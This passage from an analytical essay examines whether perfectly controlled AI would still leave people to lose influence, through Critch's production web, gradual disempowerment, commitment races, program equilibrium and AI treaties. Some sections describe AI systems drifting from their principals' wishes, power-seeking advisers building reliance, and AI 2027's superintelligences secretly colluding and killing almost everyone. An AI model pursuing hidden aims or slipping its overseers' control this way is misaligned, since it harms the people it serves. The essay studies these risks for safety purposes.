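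All four versions end the same way, so Critch calls competition in production a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, shutting down one company or aligning its AI would not stop the production web, because customers would move to another company. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving the agents strong preferences against pushing people aside.

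The claim is convincing for the early steps, since many firms could take the place of one that refused to automate. It is weaker for the last step. Four stories by one writer can show that the order of events doesn't matter much, but all four assume that the companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which nobody chose and which training shaped to produce profitable business practices. The outcome might depend a great deal on what the agents want, even if it doesn't depend on which agent does what.

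### Christiano's question and Critch's answer

In the discussion under the post, Christiano agreed that competition would make firms automate, join the web and invest heavily. A firm aligned with its shareholders would do all of that too. He asked when such a firm would use its resources against the shareholders' interests. If every machine in the firm aims to benefit them, how does that aim disappear? Competition pushes firms to invest heavily but doesn't determine what people do with the proceeds. For example, the owners of an automated factory could reinvest nearly everything for 30 years and then spend the returns on hospitals.

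Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board that all the firms were heading for an outcome none of them wanted. And he asked why, if food and oxygen ran short, machines that could still find electricity for new factories wouldn't work just as hard to feed their principals.

Critch answered with the example of the automated chief executive whose board tells it to stop consulting them. At first, regular meetings keep the company close to what the board wants. Then the board decides that the meetings slow the company down and insists on ending them, even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a bargain. The conversation that Christiano imagines never happens, because the board has given it up for speed. As for food and oxygen,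 Critch thought that companies would by then have reached many bargains about simple objectives, such as production, and few about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. Each board would have accepted its own small concessions while wishing that the others made none.

Christiano replied that this chief executive is misaligned in the ordinary sense. He considers it a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, because the AI keeps its principal content with each decision while drifting away from what the principal really wants. He argued that the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their principals but don't care. He concluded that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

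Critch then offered a case in which the technology is aligned with the people who use it. Cultures A and B both want to preserve human values, but a group within A comes to care mainly about power and efficiency. The group makes A more productive, and A starts to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the group, and B lets a similar group grow in order to keep up. Each change is too small to prompt the leaders of A and B to negotiate. In the end, people who care little about humanity's survival run both cultures.

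Christiano asked why power-seekers would defeat people who cared about human welfare but also invested to gain influence. Critch said that the easiest way to gain influence would be to invest in the power-seekers or copy them, and that their simple, shared aim would help them cooperate. Christiano saw no reason to expect this cooperation. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would weed out the generous firm. Critch suggested that highly automated firms might strike better bargains, as when two monopolies agree to charge each other less, but he and Christiano did not reach agreement.

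### What remains in dispute

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and counts a chief executive that obeys the order to go faster as highly aligned, but Christiano does not. Another participant suggested that how misaligned an AI that needs the consultations is depends on how hard they are. It is only slightly misaligned if a small team could complete one in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if they take a large part of the effort that went into training it.

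If control is perfect, Christiano is right. A perfectly controlled AI can correctly predict what its board would confirm, so the board loses nothing by cancelling the meetings. Critch's example of an automated chief executive is therefore a reason to worry about AI that falls slightly short of perfect control, but it doesn't show that perfectly controlled firms would drift from what their boards want.

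Christiano's question still has an answer if people control their AIs perfectly. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can save 1 million dollars by using a process that does 2 million dollars of damage to air and water, and that the damage falls equally on the owners of all the firms. Each firm's owners bear only 2,000 dollars of the damage their own firm does. Even if their AI explained this honestly, they would tell it to go ahead. When every firm does so, each firm's owners gain 1 million dollars and lose 2 million, though every AI has followed its orders.

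This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players. Within one country, the familiar remedy is a law against the process. All the owners would benefit from it, and their AI systems could tell them so. Another participant in the discussion argued similarly that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everyone else. In this argument, those leaders are few enough to bargain with each other, and their countries are rich enough to accept a large economic cost. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, added that people could let the aligned AI design the cooperation. Critch was less hopeful. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology this century until humanity died out.

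### Would humane competitors lose?

Critch also expects actors whose only plan is to acquire more resources to outcompete those who want something else, such as good relationships between people and their children, but Christiano thinks this would happen only very slowly.

Suppose two actors start with equal output, and each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. One reinvests everything and grows continuously at a rate of 30% a year. The other diverts a fraction *f* of its reinvestment to human ends, so its growth rate is 30% × (1 − *f*). After *t* years, its output as a share of its rival's is:

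share = e^(−0.3 × *f* × *t*)

If it diverts 1%, it still has about 94% of its rival's output after 20 years. If it diverts 20%, it has about 30%. (Adding the growth once a year instead of continuously gives 95% and 39%.)

| Share diverted to human ends | Output compared with the rival's after 20 years | After 31 years | After 46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| 5% | 74% | 63% | 50% |
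| 20% | 30% | 16% | 6% |

By the last column, the rival's economy has grown about a millionfold. Christiano gave a similar example in which the world saves 99% of its income and one person saves 95%. He estimated that the person's share of the world would roughly halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The method used here gives a fall of only about a third, which strengthens his point.

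The humane actor falls behind even less if human needs don't grow with the economy. Suppose it spends 20% of its initial output on people every year and never increases the amount. After 20 years it has about 80% of its rival's output instead of 30%, and the ratio hardly changes after that. Christiano expected something like this, because a small part of today's resources would be enough to give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living.

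Spending money on people slows a firm a little, but the firm can fall much further behind if people want to stay involved in its decisions. If each round of investment takes twice as long because a person has to approve it, the growth rate falls from 30% to 15%. After 20 years, the firm has only 5% of its rival's output. Critch's board faces this choice between staying involved and keeping up. Under perfect control, the firm rarely has to wait for people, so Christiano's view fits the thought experiment better, while Critch's fits a world in which people still have to check what their AI is doing.

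An actor can also fall behind without being ruined. The actor with 30% of its rival's output after 20 years has still grown about 120-fold and could support its people in luxury, provided the rival can't take what it has. Christiano thought this kind of competition was most likely to do harm through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that save at different rates. An army with 94% of its enemy's resources can probably deter an attack, but one with 6% may not. In a market where the fastest bidder wins every contract, even a 1% difference could be decisive.

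A tax can remove the disadvantage within a country if every firm pays it. Removing the disadvantage between countries is harder, as the third version of the production web illustrates.

### When institutions no longer need people

Critch also developed the production web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond firms. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work, think and take part, which limits how far people's needs can go unmet. AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both people's control over these systems and the systems' need for them.

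Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers spend those wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to make it. If machines do the work, households account for a smaller share of spending, and firms can earn more by supplying one another. People also have less say in economic decisions as AI makes more of them.

States need taxpayers as well as obedient officials and soldiers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from workers. If half of them go on strike, it loses 40% of its revenue and has to take their demands seriously. If automation reduces the workers' share of revenue to 5%, the same strike costs the government 2.5% of its revenue. Elections could continue, but an administration run by AI would have less reason to care about the result.

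Culture has depended on people too. Songs, beliefs and customs used to spread only from person to person, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it tended to die out. AI can now produce and spread these itself, and some may spread because they exploit human weaknesses.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying and the media, which may bring it weaker regulation and higher profits. People who have lost economic influence would then find it harder to regain it through politics. They argue that this loss of influence could occur even if every AI system pursued the goals of its task, and that it could become effectively irreversible.

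The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may still be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need. Growth can turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Suppose household incomes rise tenfold while automated firms bid the price of land up a hundredfold. Families can then buy far more manufactured goods but only a tenth as much of the land needed to grow food.

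People might keep their influence by owning the machines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) cites an essay on this question, Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025). One worry is that ownership could become a formality, much as British officials do many things in the king's name that he doesn't decide. The comparison fits obedient AI less well, because the king's ministers have aims and supporters of their own, while an AI under perfect control has no aims except its owner's. An owner would lose real power only if other people changed the law or took the property by force. That could easily happen to small shareholders with no other influence over the state, so ownership protects people only as long as somebody enforces it.

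Hendrycks and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect companies to replace human managers because keeping them would put a company at an economic disadvantage, though nobody intends to surrender authority. Once AI sets the pace, companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually people lose the skills to take over again, and switching off the AI becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

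### Which versions need misalignment

These accounts combine three different ways of losing influence, and only one of them needs AI that departs from its principal's wishes.

| Version | Who still controls the AI | Who loses influence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated ownership | Owners and governments | People who command no powerful AI | Institutions that no longer need most people's work or consent |
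| Competitive institutions | Office-holders, who can't change course without losing to rivals | Nearly everyone, including the office-holders in practice | High costs of restraint, and no agreement between rivals |
| Accumulated misalignment | Nobody fully | Everyone | Many small departures from what principals want |

Concentrated ownership is the version easiest to reconcile with perfect control. Every AI obeys its owner, and most people lose their influence because they own little and nobody needs them. A permanent loss would be a catastrophe by the definition used here, even if the owners are generous. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* find this version more convincing than the claim that all people would lose power together. Competition isn't strictly necessary, since a monopolist could automate too, but it makes keeping human workers expensive for any firm that would like to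 keep them.

The competitive version explains how even the people in charge might lose their influence. One defence of the paper is that companies and states will deploy most AI, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. AI aligned to such an institution would serve the institution's interests, and the institution might outlast the influence of anyone inside it. But under perfect control, a board or cabinet can always order a change of course, and its AI will obey. However, there may be no course that both protects human influence and lets the institution survive. The arithmetic above suggests that firms usually have such a course, because providing for people costs little. Armed forces have less room, because waiting for human approval may lose them the battle.

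Critch's original production web is a case of accumulated misalignment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical forum post, also interprets the threat as involving mild misalignment rather than deliberate sabotage. If that reading is right, perfect control would remove much of the danger. The two versions in which AI obeys would remain, and *Gradual Disempowerment* needs them to support its claim that drift could happen without disobedience.

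### Evidence so far

Researchers have begun to study how people come to rely on AI, mostly by looking at individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who consults an AI adviser. At each step, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done without it. ε represents the person's reliance on the adviser, which grows with use and fades with disuse. A power-seeking adviser can therefore use its current influence to gain more later.

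For example, suppose ε starts at 10% and each day of use closes 2% of the remaining gap to full reliance. After 100 days, ε is about 88%. If each day without the adviser reduces ε by 2% of its current value, it falls to about 12% after 100 days. The person can recover only by giving up the adviser for a while, and competition makes that expensive for a firm. The model leaves out people who learn from advice and form a better plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It may therefore exaggerate how much influence a person gives up. Under perfect control, the adviser wouldn't seek power for itself, but a company that controlled it could use customers' growing reliance to influence them.

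*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It counts people as empowered in a situation if they see reality accurately, sense what matters to them and act on it, so deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself. The study describes the societal loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the situations it examines, so its findings are only indirect evidence about whether institutions will stop needing people. It also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI acting alone. If so, people may first lose influence to other people who use AI.

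Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure gradual disempowerment in a whole society. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that the concept still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone. The paper notes that Kulveit and colleagues themselves want research on how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and on where the tipping points lie. Without such measures, forecasts that human influence will decline are hard to test.

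### Could people reverse the process?

Handing over decisions is not enough to cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. People often delegate a decision while keeping the power to change the rules or replace whoever decides. An airline passenger, for example, has almost no influence over the flight but can choose another airline next time.

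*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. It argues that work on coups is more urgent because a coup may leave no time to respond. It adds that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake. The argument that people could understand and respond is even stronger under perfect control, because the AI would tell its principal honestly what was happening. But the AI would help whoever its principal is, and a citizen who rents an assistant from a company that answers to the government may find that it won't help her organise against that government.

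Time also helps only if reversing the process stays affordable. Suppose that taking back control would cost a country 1% of its output today, and that the cost grows by a quarter every year as people lose skills and firms rebuild around AI. The cost would reach about 9% after ten years and 87% after 20. A government facing an election next year has little reason to pay even the 1%. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* treats this kind of short-sighted policy as one cause of the decline in human influence, with effects that spread through the economy, politics and culture.

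Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such forecasts leave out most of what societies do. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. The society it describes slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although history suggests there would be strikes, protest movements, political conflict and sudden reversals. People also react to what they expect to happen. If depositors think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the AI exists.

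Given this objection, a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence is much less likely. The objection doesn't show that the opposition would win, and Jedlička himself expects that the future could go in several directions. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed while firms and states still depend on the people who resist.

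## Whether agreements or obedient AI could solve the problem

Most of these dangers would shrink if rival principals could make and keep agreements, and obedient AI might help them do so. Vanessa Kosoy made this case in the discussion of Critch's production web. As she understood Critch, competition pushes AI systems to give up alignment for capability unless somebody designs them to make deals with one another, so researchers need to work out how to build cooperative AI. She replied that people with obedient AI can assign it that research. She added that even an AI not designed to cooperate could design a cooperative successor, and that it would have reason to become cooperative itself if it saw even a small chance of its rivals doing the same. Kosoy wanted more research, but she found it plausible that solving alignment would also solve cooperation.

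Her reply depends on four premises:

1. A bargain exists that every principal prefers to competition.
2. The AI systems can find it.
3. Each side can trust the other to keep it.
4. The principals want it enough to order it.

The easiest premise to accept is that a better bargain exists. Both states in a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to mutual defection, and war destroys things the two sides could have divided. The premise fails when principals want destruction for its own sake, or when firms all profit from a race while the public bears the harm.

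### Can AI systems find the bargain?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that greater capability will make AI better at cooperating. Developers mostly train and test AI on fixed texts and exams, which don't react to what it does. After deployment, the AI meets people, institutions and other AI systems that change their behaviour in response to it. In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. Every system does its job flawlessly, but hundreds of people go without dinner while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants.

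Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and they argue that one agent can't solve it alone. But in Kosoy's reply, several AI systems would negotiate for several principals. Trivedi and colleagues also take as their limiting case an AI that can anticipate everything except the reactions to its own deployment, so they assume it lacks the ability in dispute. An AI competent enough for perfect control would foresee the overbooking and warn its principal. It might still make the phantom bookings, because its user would get fewer tables if it alone stopped.

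In experiments, language models have often failed to preserve shared resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had five AI agents share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents talked and chose their catches, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if each took 12, the lake would be empty in the third month. The researchers ran this game and two similar ones for up to 12 simulated months with a range of models, and even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which suggests that some of the failures came from poor foresight rather than a conflict of interest.

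In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) had models play simple games with each other and with fixed strategies. GPT-4 did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but after a single defection by its partner it kept defecting, even if the partner cooperated from then on. It did worse at games where the players have to take turns getting their preferred outcome.

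Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, so their failures are poor evidence about AI competent enough for perfect control. Success in a fishing game would not be conclusive either, because its agents have no secrets worth killing for and can't conquer one another.

### Programs that read each other

Trust is harder to establish, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. But software has an advantage over a government's promise because another party can, in principle, read its code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

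In the prisoner's dilemma of Matrix 1, state A could submit a program that chooses restraint if the other program is an exact copy of it and deploys otherwise. If B submits the same program, both programs choose restraint and each state gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program deploys and B gets at most 1. Neither state gains by switching, so joint restraint is an equilibrium, even though the states play only once and nobody enforces the result.

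Against a rival that always deploys, A gets 1 from submitting the program, the same as from deploying outright. If B submits the same program with probability *p* and otherwise deploys, A expects 1 + 2*p* from the program and 1 from deploying outright. The program is therefore the better choice for any *p* above zero, which is how Kosoy's small chance of cooperation could be enough.

But the program is fragile. One extra space in B's version makes the two texts different, so both states deploy. If A and B chose independently from 100 equally sensible versions, they would match only 1% of the time. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that doesn't need an exact copy. With a small probability, say 5%, it chooses restraint without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's choice. When two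 such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, always in restraint. Against a rival that always deploys, the program gets 0.95 on average instead of 1, a small loss for the chance of getting 3.

Both designs require each state to know what program the other is really running. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A state could also show inspectors one model and run another in a hidden data centre. A government that let a rival inspect its military AI would also reveal the system's weaknesses, much as Japan would have lost its advantage in 1904 by revealing its war plan.

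Perfect control over AI also makes it harder for a state to commit itself. A program commits a state only if the state can't replace the program after its rival has read it, but a state with perfect control can always give a new order. To make its promise believable, the state would have to give up some of that control.

Tennenholtz also showed that such programs can support any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself, including very unequal ones. In Matrix 1, each state can guarantee itself 1. In one equilibrium, B always restrains itself and A deploys 60% of the time, which gives A an average of 3.6 and B 1.2. If B chose a program that held out for more, A's program would deploy. So states that could read each other's programs would still have to settle whose terms to accept.

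### An AI built to enforce a treaty

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, describes another way for two states to bind themselves. They jointly design a new AI that always obeys a treaty they have agreed on, and each replaces its own AI with the new one while the other state watches. According to an appendix, anyone who can align a superintelligence to a company's written specification can also align one to a treaty.

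Replacing AI systems with ones that obey the treaty discourages cheating. Suppose two countries each have AI systems with a total strength of 100, and each has replaced 30% of them. If one government then breaks the treaty, it has 70 on its side against the other country's 100 and the 30 in its own country that obey the treaty. Its own treaty-bound systems would also search for a hidden data centre and expose it.

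This protection is weak at first, especially if one country is ahead. If the two countries' strengths are 150 and 100, the stronger one could break the treaty and still outmatch everything against it until it had replaced a sixth of its systems. With a fivefold lead, it could do so until it had replaced 40%. The stronger country could reassure the weaker one by starting first, but it would be giving up its lead voluntarily.

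In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese superintelligences have their own aims, and the treaty between the two countries is a sham. The AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, which serves those aims and eventually kills almost everyone. If both governments had perfect control of their AI systems, the systems would not conspire against them. But each government would still have to make sure that a system the other's AI had helped design was not secretly loyal to the other government.

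The joint AI would solve the commitment problem because neither government could order it to break the treaty. This also means that neither government would have perfect control over the most powerful AI in its own country. Everyone else would be subject to a single system enforcing terms that two governments had written.

### Committing too early

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose purely by consequences and therefore give in to a credible threat, however it arose. Whoever commits first can exploit this. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. But if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

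In the following hypothetical game, two states divide the gains from a peaceful settlement, and each can order its AI to commit irrevocably to demanding the larger share.

Matrix 6: committing early to a large demand

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| A commits | 7, 3 | −20, −20 |

If B commits with probability *p*, A expects 7 − 27*p* from committing and 5 − 2*p* from waiting, so A does better by committing whenever *p* is below 8%. If each state thinks the other has only a 5% chance of committing, both commit and each gets −20. Waiting to learn more would protect both, but a state that waits may discover that its rival has already committed.

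Good intentions don't prevent this. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about what a fair demand is. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose a joint project creates 12 units of benefit, of which A can use at most 10 and B at most 6. The Nash solution gives each side 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side 75% of its maximum, which is 7.5 for A and 4.5 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to 13.5, more than the 12 available, and each considers the other a bully.

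One objection is that harmful threats are fairly rare among people, so they should also be rare among AI systems. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do so by changing its own code. He adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. He says the problem might be serious but does not present it as the default outcome.

Perfect control gives people some protection, since the AI makes a commitment only if its principal wants it to. A government could order its AI to consult it before making any irrevocable threat. In the discussion of Critch's stories, one participant described how war could still follow from commitments the principals approved, if their AI systems recommended hair-trigger threats in good faith but were worse at bargaining than everyone believed. Another replied that leaders were unlikely to hand such decisions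 irreversibly to systems that incompetent, and that a powerful AI should warn them accurately of the danger. The reply is convincing for the thought experiment, because perfect control includes competence. But it doesn't cover a government that hears the warning and commits anyway because it expects its rival to back down.

AI systems might also make failed bargains less destructive. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, concerns changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. For example, two sides might agree that if their demands clash, they will accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which agents prefer a rule that leaves each at least as well off as if it had fully conceded. In Matrix 6, that rule would guarantee each state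 a payoff of 3 instead of −20. The result depends on assumptions that the researchers still want to relax. An agent that waits until the other side has committed might also lose the chance of such an arrangement.

### When principals don't want the bargain

A bargain also requires information that principals have reason to hide. A jointly built AI could help by inspecting both sides' secrets and reporting only what the negotiators need. In the earlier example of hidden strength, B risks war with a low offer because it doesn't know whether A has a secret weapon. The AI could confirm that the weapon exists without revealing how it works. If A had the weapon, it would invite an inspection to get a better offer, so B could infer from the lack of an invitation that A had no weapon. This would remove the chance of war, provided that both states trusted the AI with their secrets.

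Some principals may still prefer conflict. In a different branch of *AI 2027*, American researchers succeed in aligning their AI, which presents the President with three strategies. The United States can hold back and let China overtake it, race hard and risk war, or make a deal that gives both countries most of what they want. The President chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight. The story is fictional, but a leader could make the same choice even with an obedient and competent AI, because the AI can find an excellent treaty but can't make its principal sign it.

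A bargain that suits the principals may harm other people. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. This cooperation benefited the sellers, but their customers paid more. Two governments with obedient AI could similarly agree to respect each other's power and help each other suppress opposition at home. That would prevent a war between them but make it more likely that most people permanently lose their influence.

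Kosoy's reply is therefore strongest when the principals fear the same disaster, have roughly equal power and can inspect each other's systems. It is much weaker when one side expects to win, or when the people who would suffer have no AI bargaining for them.

### Copying a ruthless rival's strategy

A humane principal that can't reach an agreement with its rivals might still keep up with them by copying their methods. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) considered this idea for competition between people and AI systems with aims of their own. The assumption is that whatever such an AI could do to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence, which they could later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a proof about certain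 board games, in which the first player can copy any winning strategy the second player might have.

If AI systems with their own aims held 1% of the world's resources and people held 99%, people could divide into 99 groups, each holding 1%. If each group copied the AI systems' strategy, people could expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

Christiano's exceptions begin with unsolved alignment, since people can't copy a strategy that depends on highly capable AI if they have no such AI they can trust. Perfect control removes that exception but leaves others:

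- People are fragile. An AI could threaten them with a pandemic, and they couldn't threaten it with the same thing.
- An unscrupulous AI can use any argument that persuades people, while people want to be persuaded only by good arguments.
- People care about more than the distant future. If the AI spends its whole 1% on long-term influence and people spend a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share of that influence rises to about 9%. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage that doesn't keep growing.

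Some of these exceptions are less serious if the ruthless competitor is a person with obedient AI. A dictator can also catch a disease, for example, though he would be much safer than his victims if he had a secret vaccine.

Wei Dai, who often writes about these questions, objected that an obedient AI defers to its user even when the user is mistaken. A user who doesn't understand a subtle strategy may never order it, so the AI could do much worse than a rival that plans for itself. Christiano answered that orders can be broad, such as telling the AI to make money and ensure that its owner stays in control of it. The test used here is whether the principal would confirm the order after an honest account. By that test, Christiano's answer works for subtle methods, but it doesn't protect a principal whose aims are foolish. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to badly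 aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Even if the assumption holds, it only covers how influence is divided. Competition could still destroy what the competitors are fighting over. If two states both copy the most aggressive strategy available, they may keep equal shares of influence and still end up in the worst cell of Matrix 1. The assumption is therefore better evidence against ruthless competitors slowly winning than against war.

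### Agreement before a rival deploys

One participant in the debate with Critch thought that capable aligned AI could handle the technical side of cooperation, and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing the AI. A government may have to act before it has an AI that could negotiate on its behalf.

Such a government faces the rival AI deployment problem if it has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years and it sees this as a threat to its interests. It can accept the deployment, seek an agreement beforehand, or threaten coercion.

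Giving in to a rival avoids a fight but leaves the rival free to use its AI as it likes. States have sometimes accepted losing ground to a rival. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and Britain gave up its leading position to the United States without a war. But the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 of them ended in war.

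Coercion can begin with sanctions or sabotage and escalate to military strikes. Governments used or threatened all of these against Iran's nuclear programme. Sanctions helped bring about an agreement in 2015, and the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. Such measures tend to delay a determined state rather than stop it, and they are more dangerous against a great power that can retaliate.

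An agreement before deployment would need to cover both proof that the AI is aligned and the purposes for which its owner may use it. Almost every state would accept a rule against AI that nobody controls. If alignment were solved, that part of the agreement would be easy, and states would dispute the purposes. Governments could probably agree on medical research or clean energy. Physics research would be harder to agree on because it could produce new weapons as well as new sources of power. Even preventing global catastrophes might be controversial if it required one state to monitor the others.

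States could verify some of these limits. They could:

- count advanced chips and inspect the data centres that use them
- require advance notice of large training runs, and electronic locks that need both states' permission before a run begins
- examine training data, for example to check that a model isn't practising war games
- interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, who helped to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme

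They could instead build the AI together in one international project, where each would have direct access to the work.

These methods are better suited to limiting how much AI a state has than how the state uses it. A data centre takes years to build and is hard to hide, while a government can change an obedient AI's orders in seconds. An agreement on how AI is used would therefore need continuous monitoring, which states would find much more intrusive than a count of chips.

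The more a state could gain by cheating, the more reliable verification must be. In Matrix 1, a state gets 3 from joint restraint, 4 if it deploys secretly and succeeds, and 1 if its rival finds out in time and deploys too. Cheating leaves a state worse off on average if inspectors catch more than a third of violations in time. If successful cheating were worth 100 because it brought lasting dominance, they would have to catch about 98%. An agreement is therefore much easier to verify if states make it before any of them is close to a decisive advantage.

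Political obstacles can prevent a deal even where the technical means exist. In December 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, China fears an insurmountable American lead and wants both countries to slow down. Both have been developing ways to verify an agreement, but neither wants to be seen as giving in, and neither fully believes that inspections would detect cheating. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

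### The accord and dialogue of September 2026

Real governments have so far agreed to much less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

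Outside auditors could give each company some assurance that its competitors are keeping their promises, which would help in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would also need to expect a penalty for breaking its word, and the only penalty under a voluntary accord is embarrassment. The American government could impose penalties by law, so the lack of stronger ones is a political choice. The accord also mainly addresses how well companies control their AI, so it would do little about the dangers that remain under perfect control, such as a government using obedient AI to attack a rival.

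The agreement with China addresses the harder case, in which no government has authority over the parties. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

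A dialogue sets no limit on what either country may build or deploy, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. The incident channel could still prevent a war that neither government wants. If an American system raised a false alarm during a crisis, American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts about it before retaliating. This would help only if they had time to ask and believed the answer. The channel would do much less to stop a preventive attack, which doesn't depend on a misunderstanding.

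## Whether building the tool and using it wisely are separate problems

Agreements such as the White House accord try to influence how people develop and use AI, while alignment research tries to make the AI do what its principal wants. Many writers treat these as separate problems, as Bostrom did when he distinguished the control problem from the political problem. They could mean any of three claims:

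- Distinctness: the problems ask for different things, so a solution to one is not by definition a solution to the other.
- Insufficiency: in practice, solving alignment would leave much of the danger in place.
- Independence: people can work on one problem without affecting the other.

The easiest claim to defend is that building the tool and using it wisely are distinct problems. Obedient armies have served cruel governments, and a well-meaning government could own an AI that ignores it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment need not have the same causes or require the same safeguards. For example, a reliable off switch would not stop a ruler who wants to keep the AI running. A person can control an AI without using it wisely, but wise use does depend on control, because an AI that nobody can rely on is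 best left switched off.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfect control does not guarantee a good outcome in their delegation games. Two other papers defend stronger versions of this claim.

### One risk out of five

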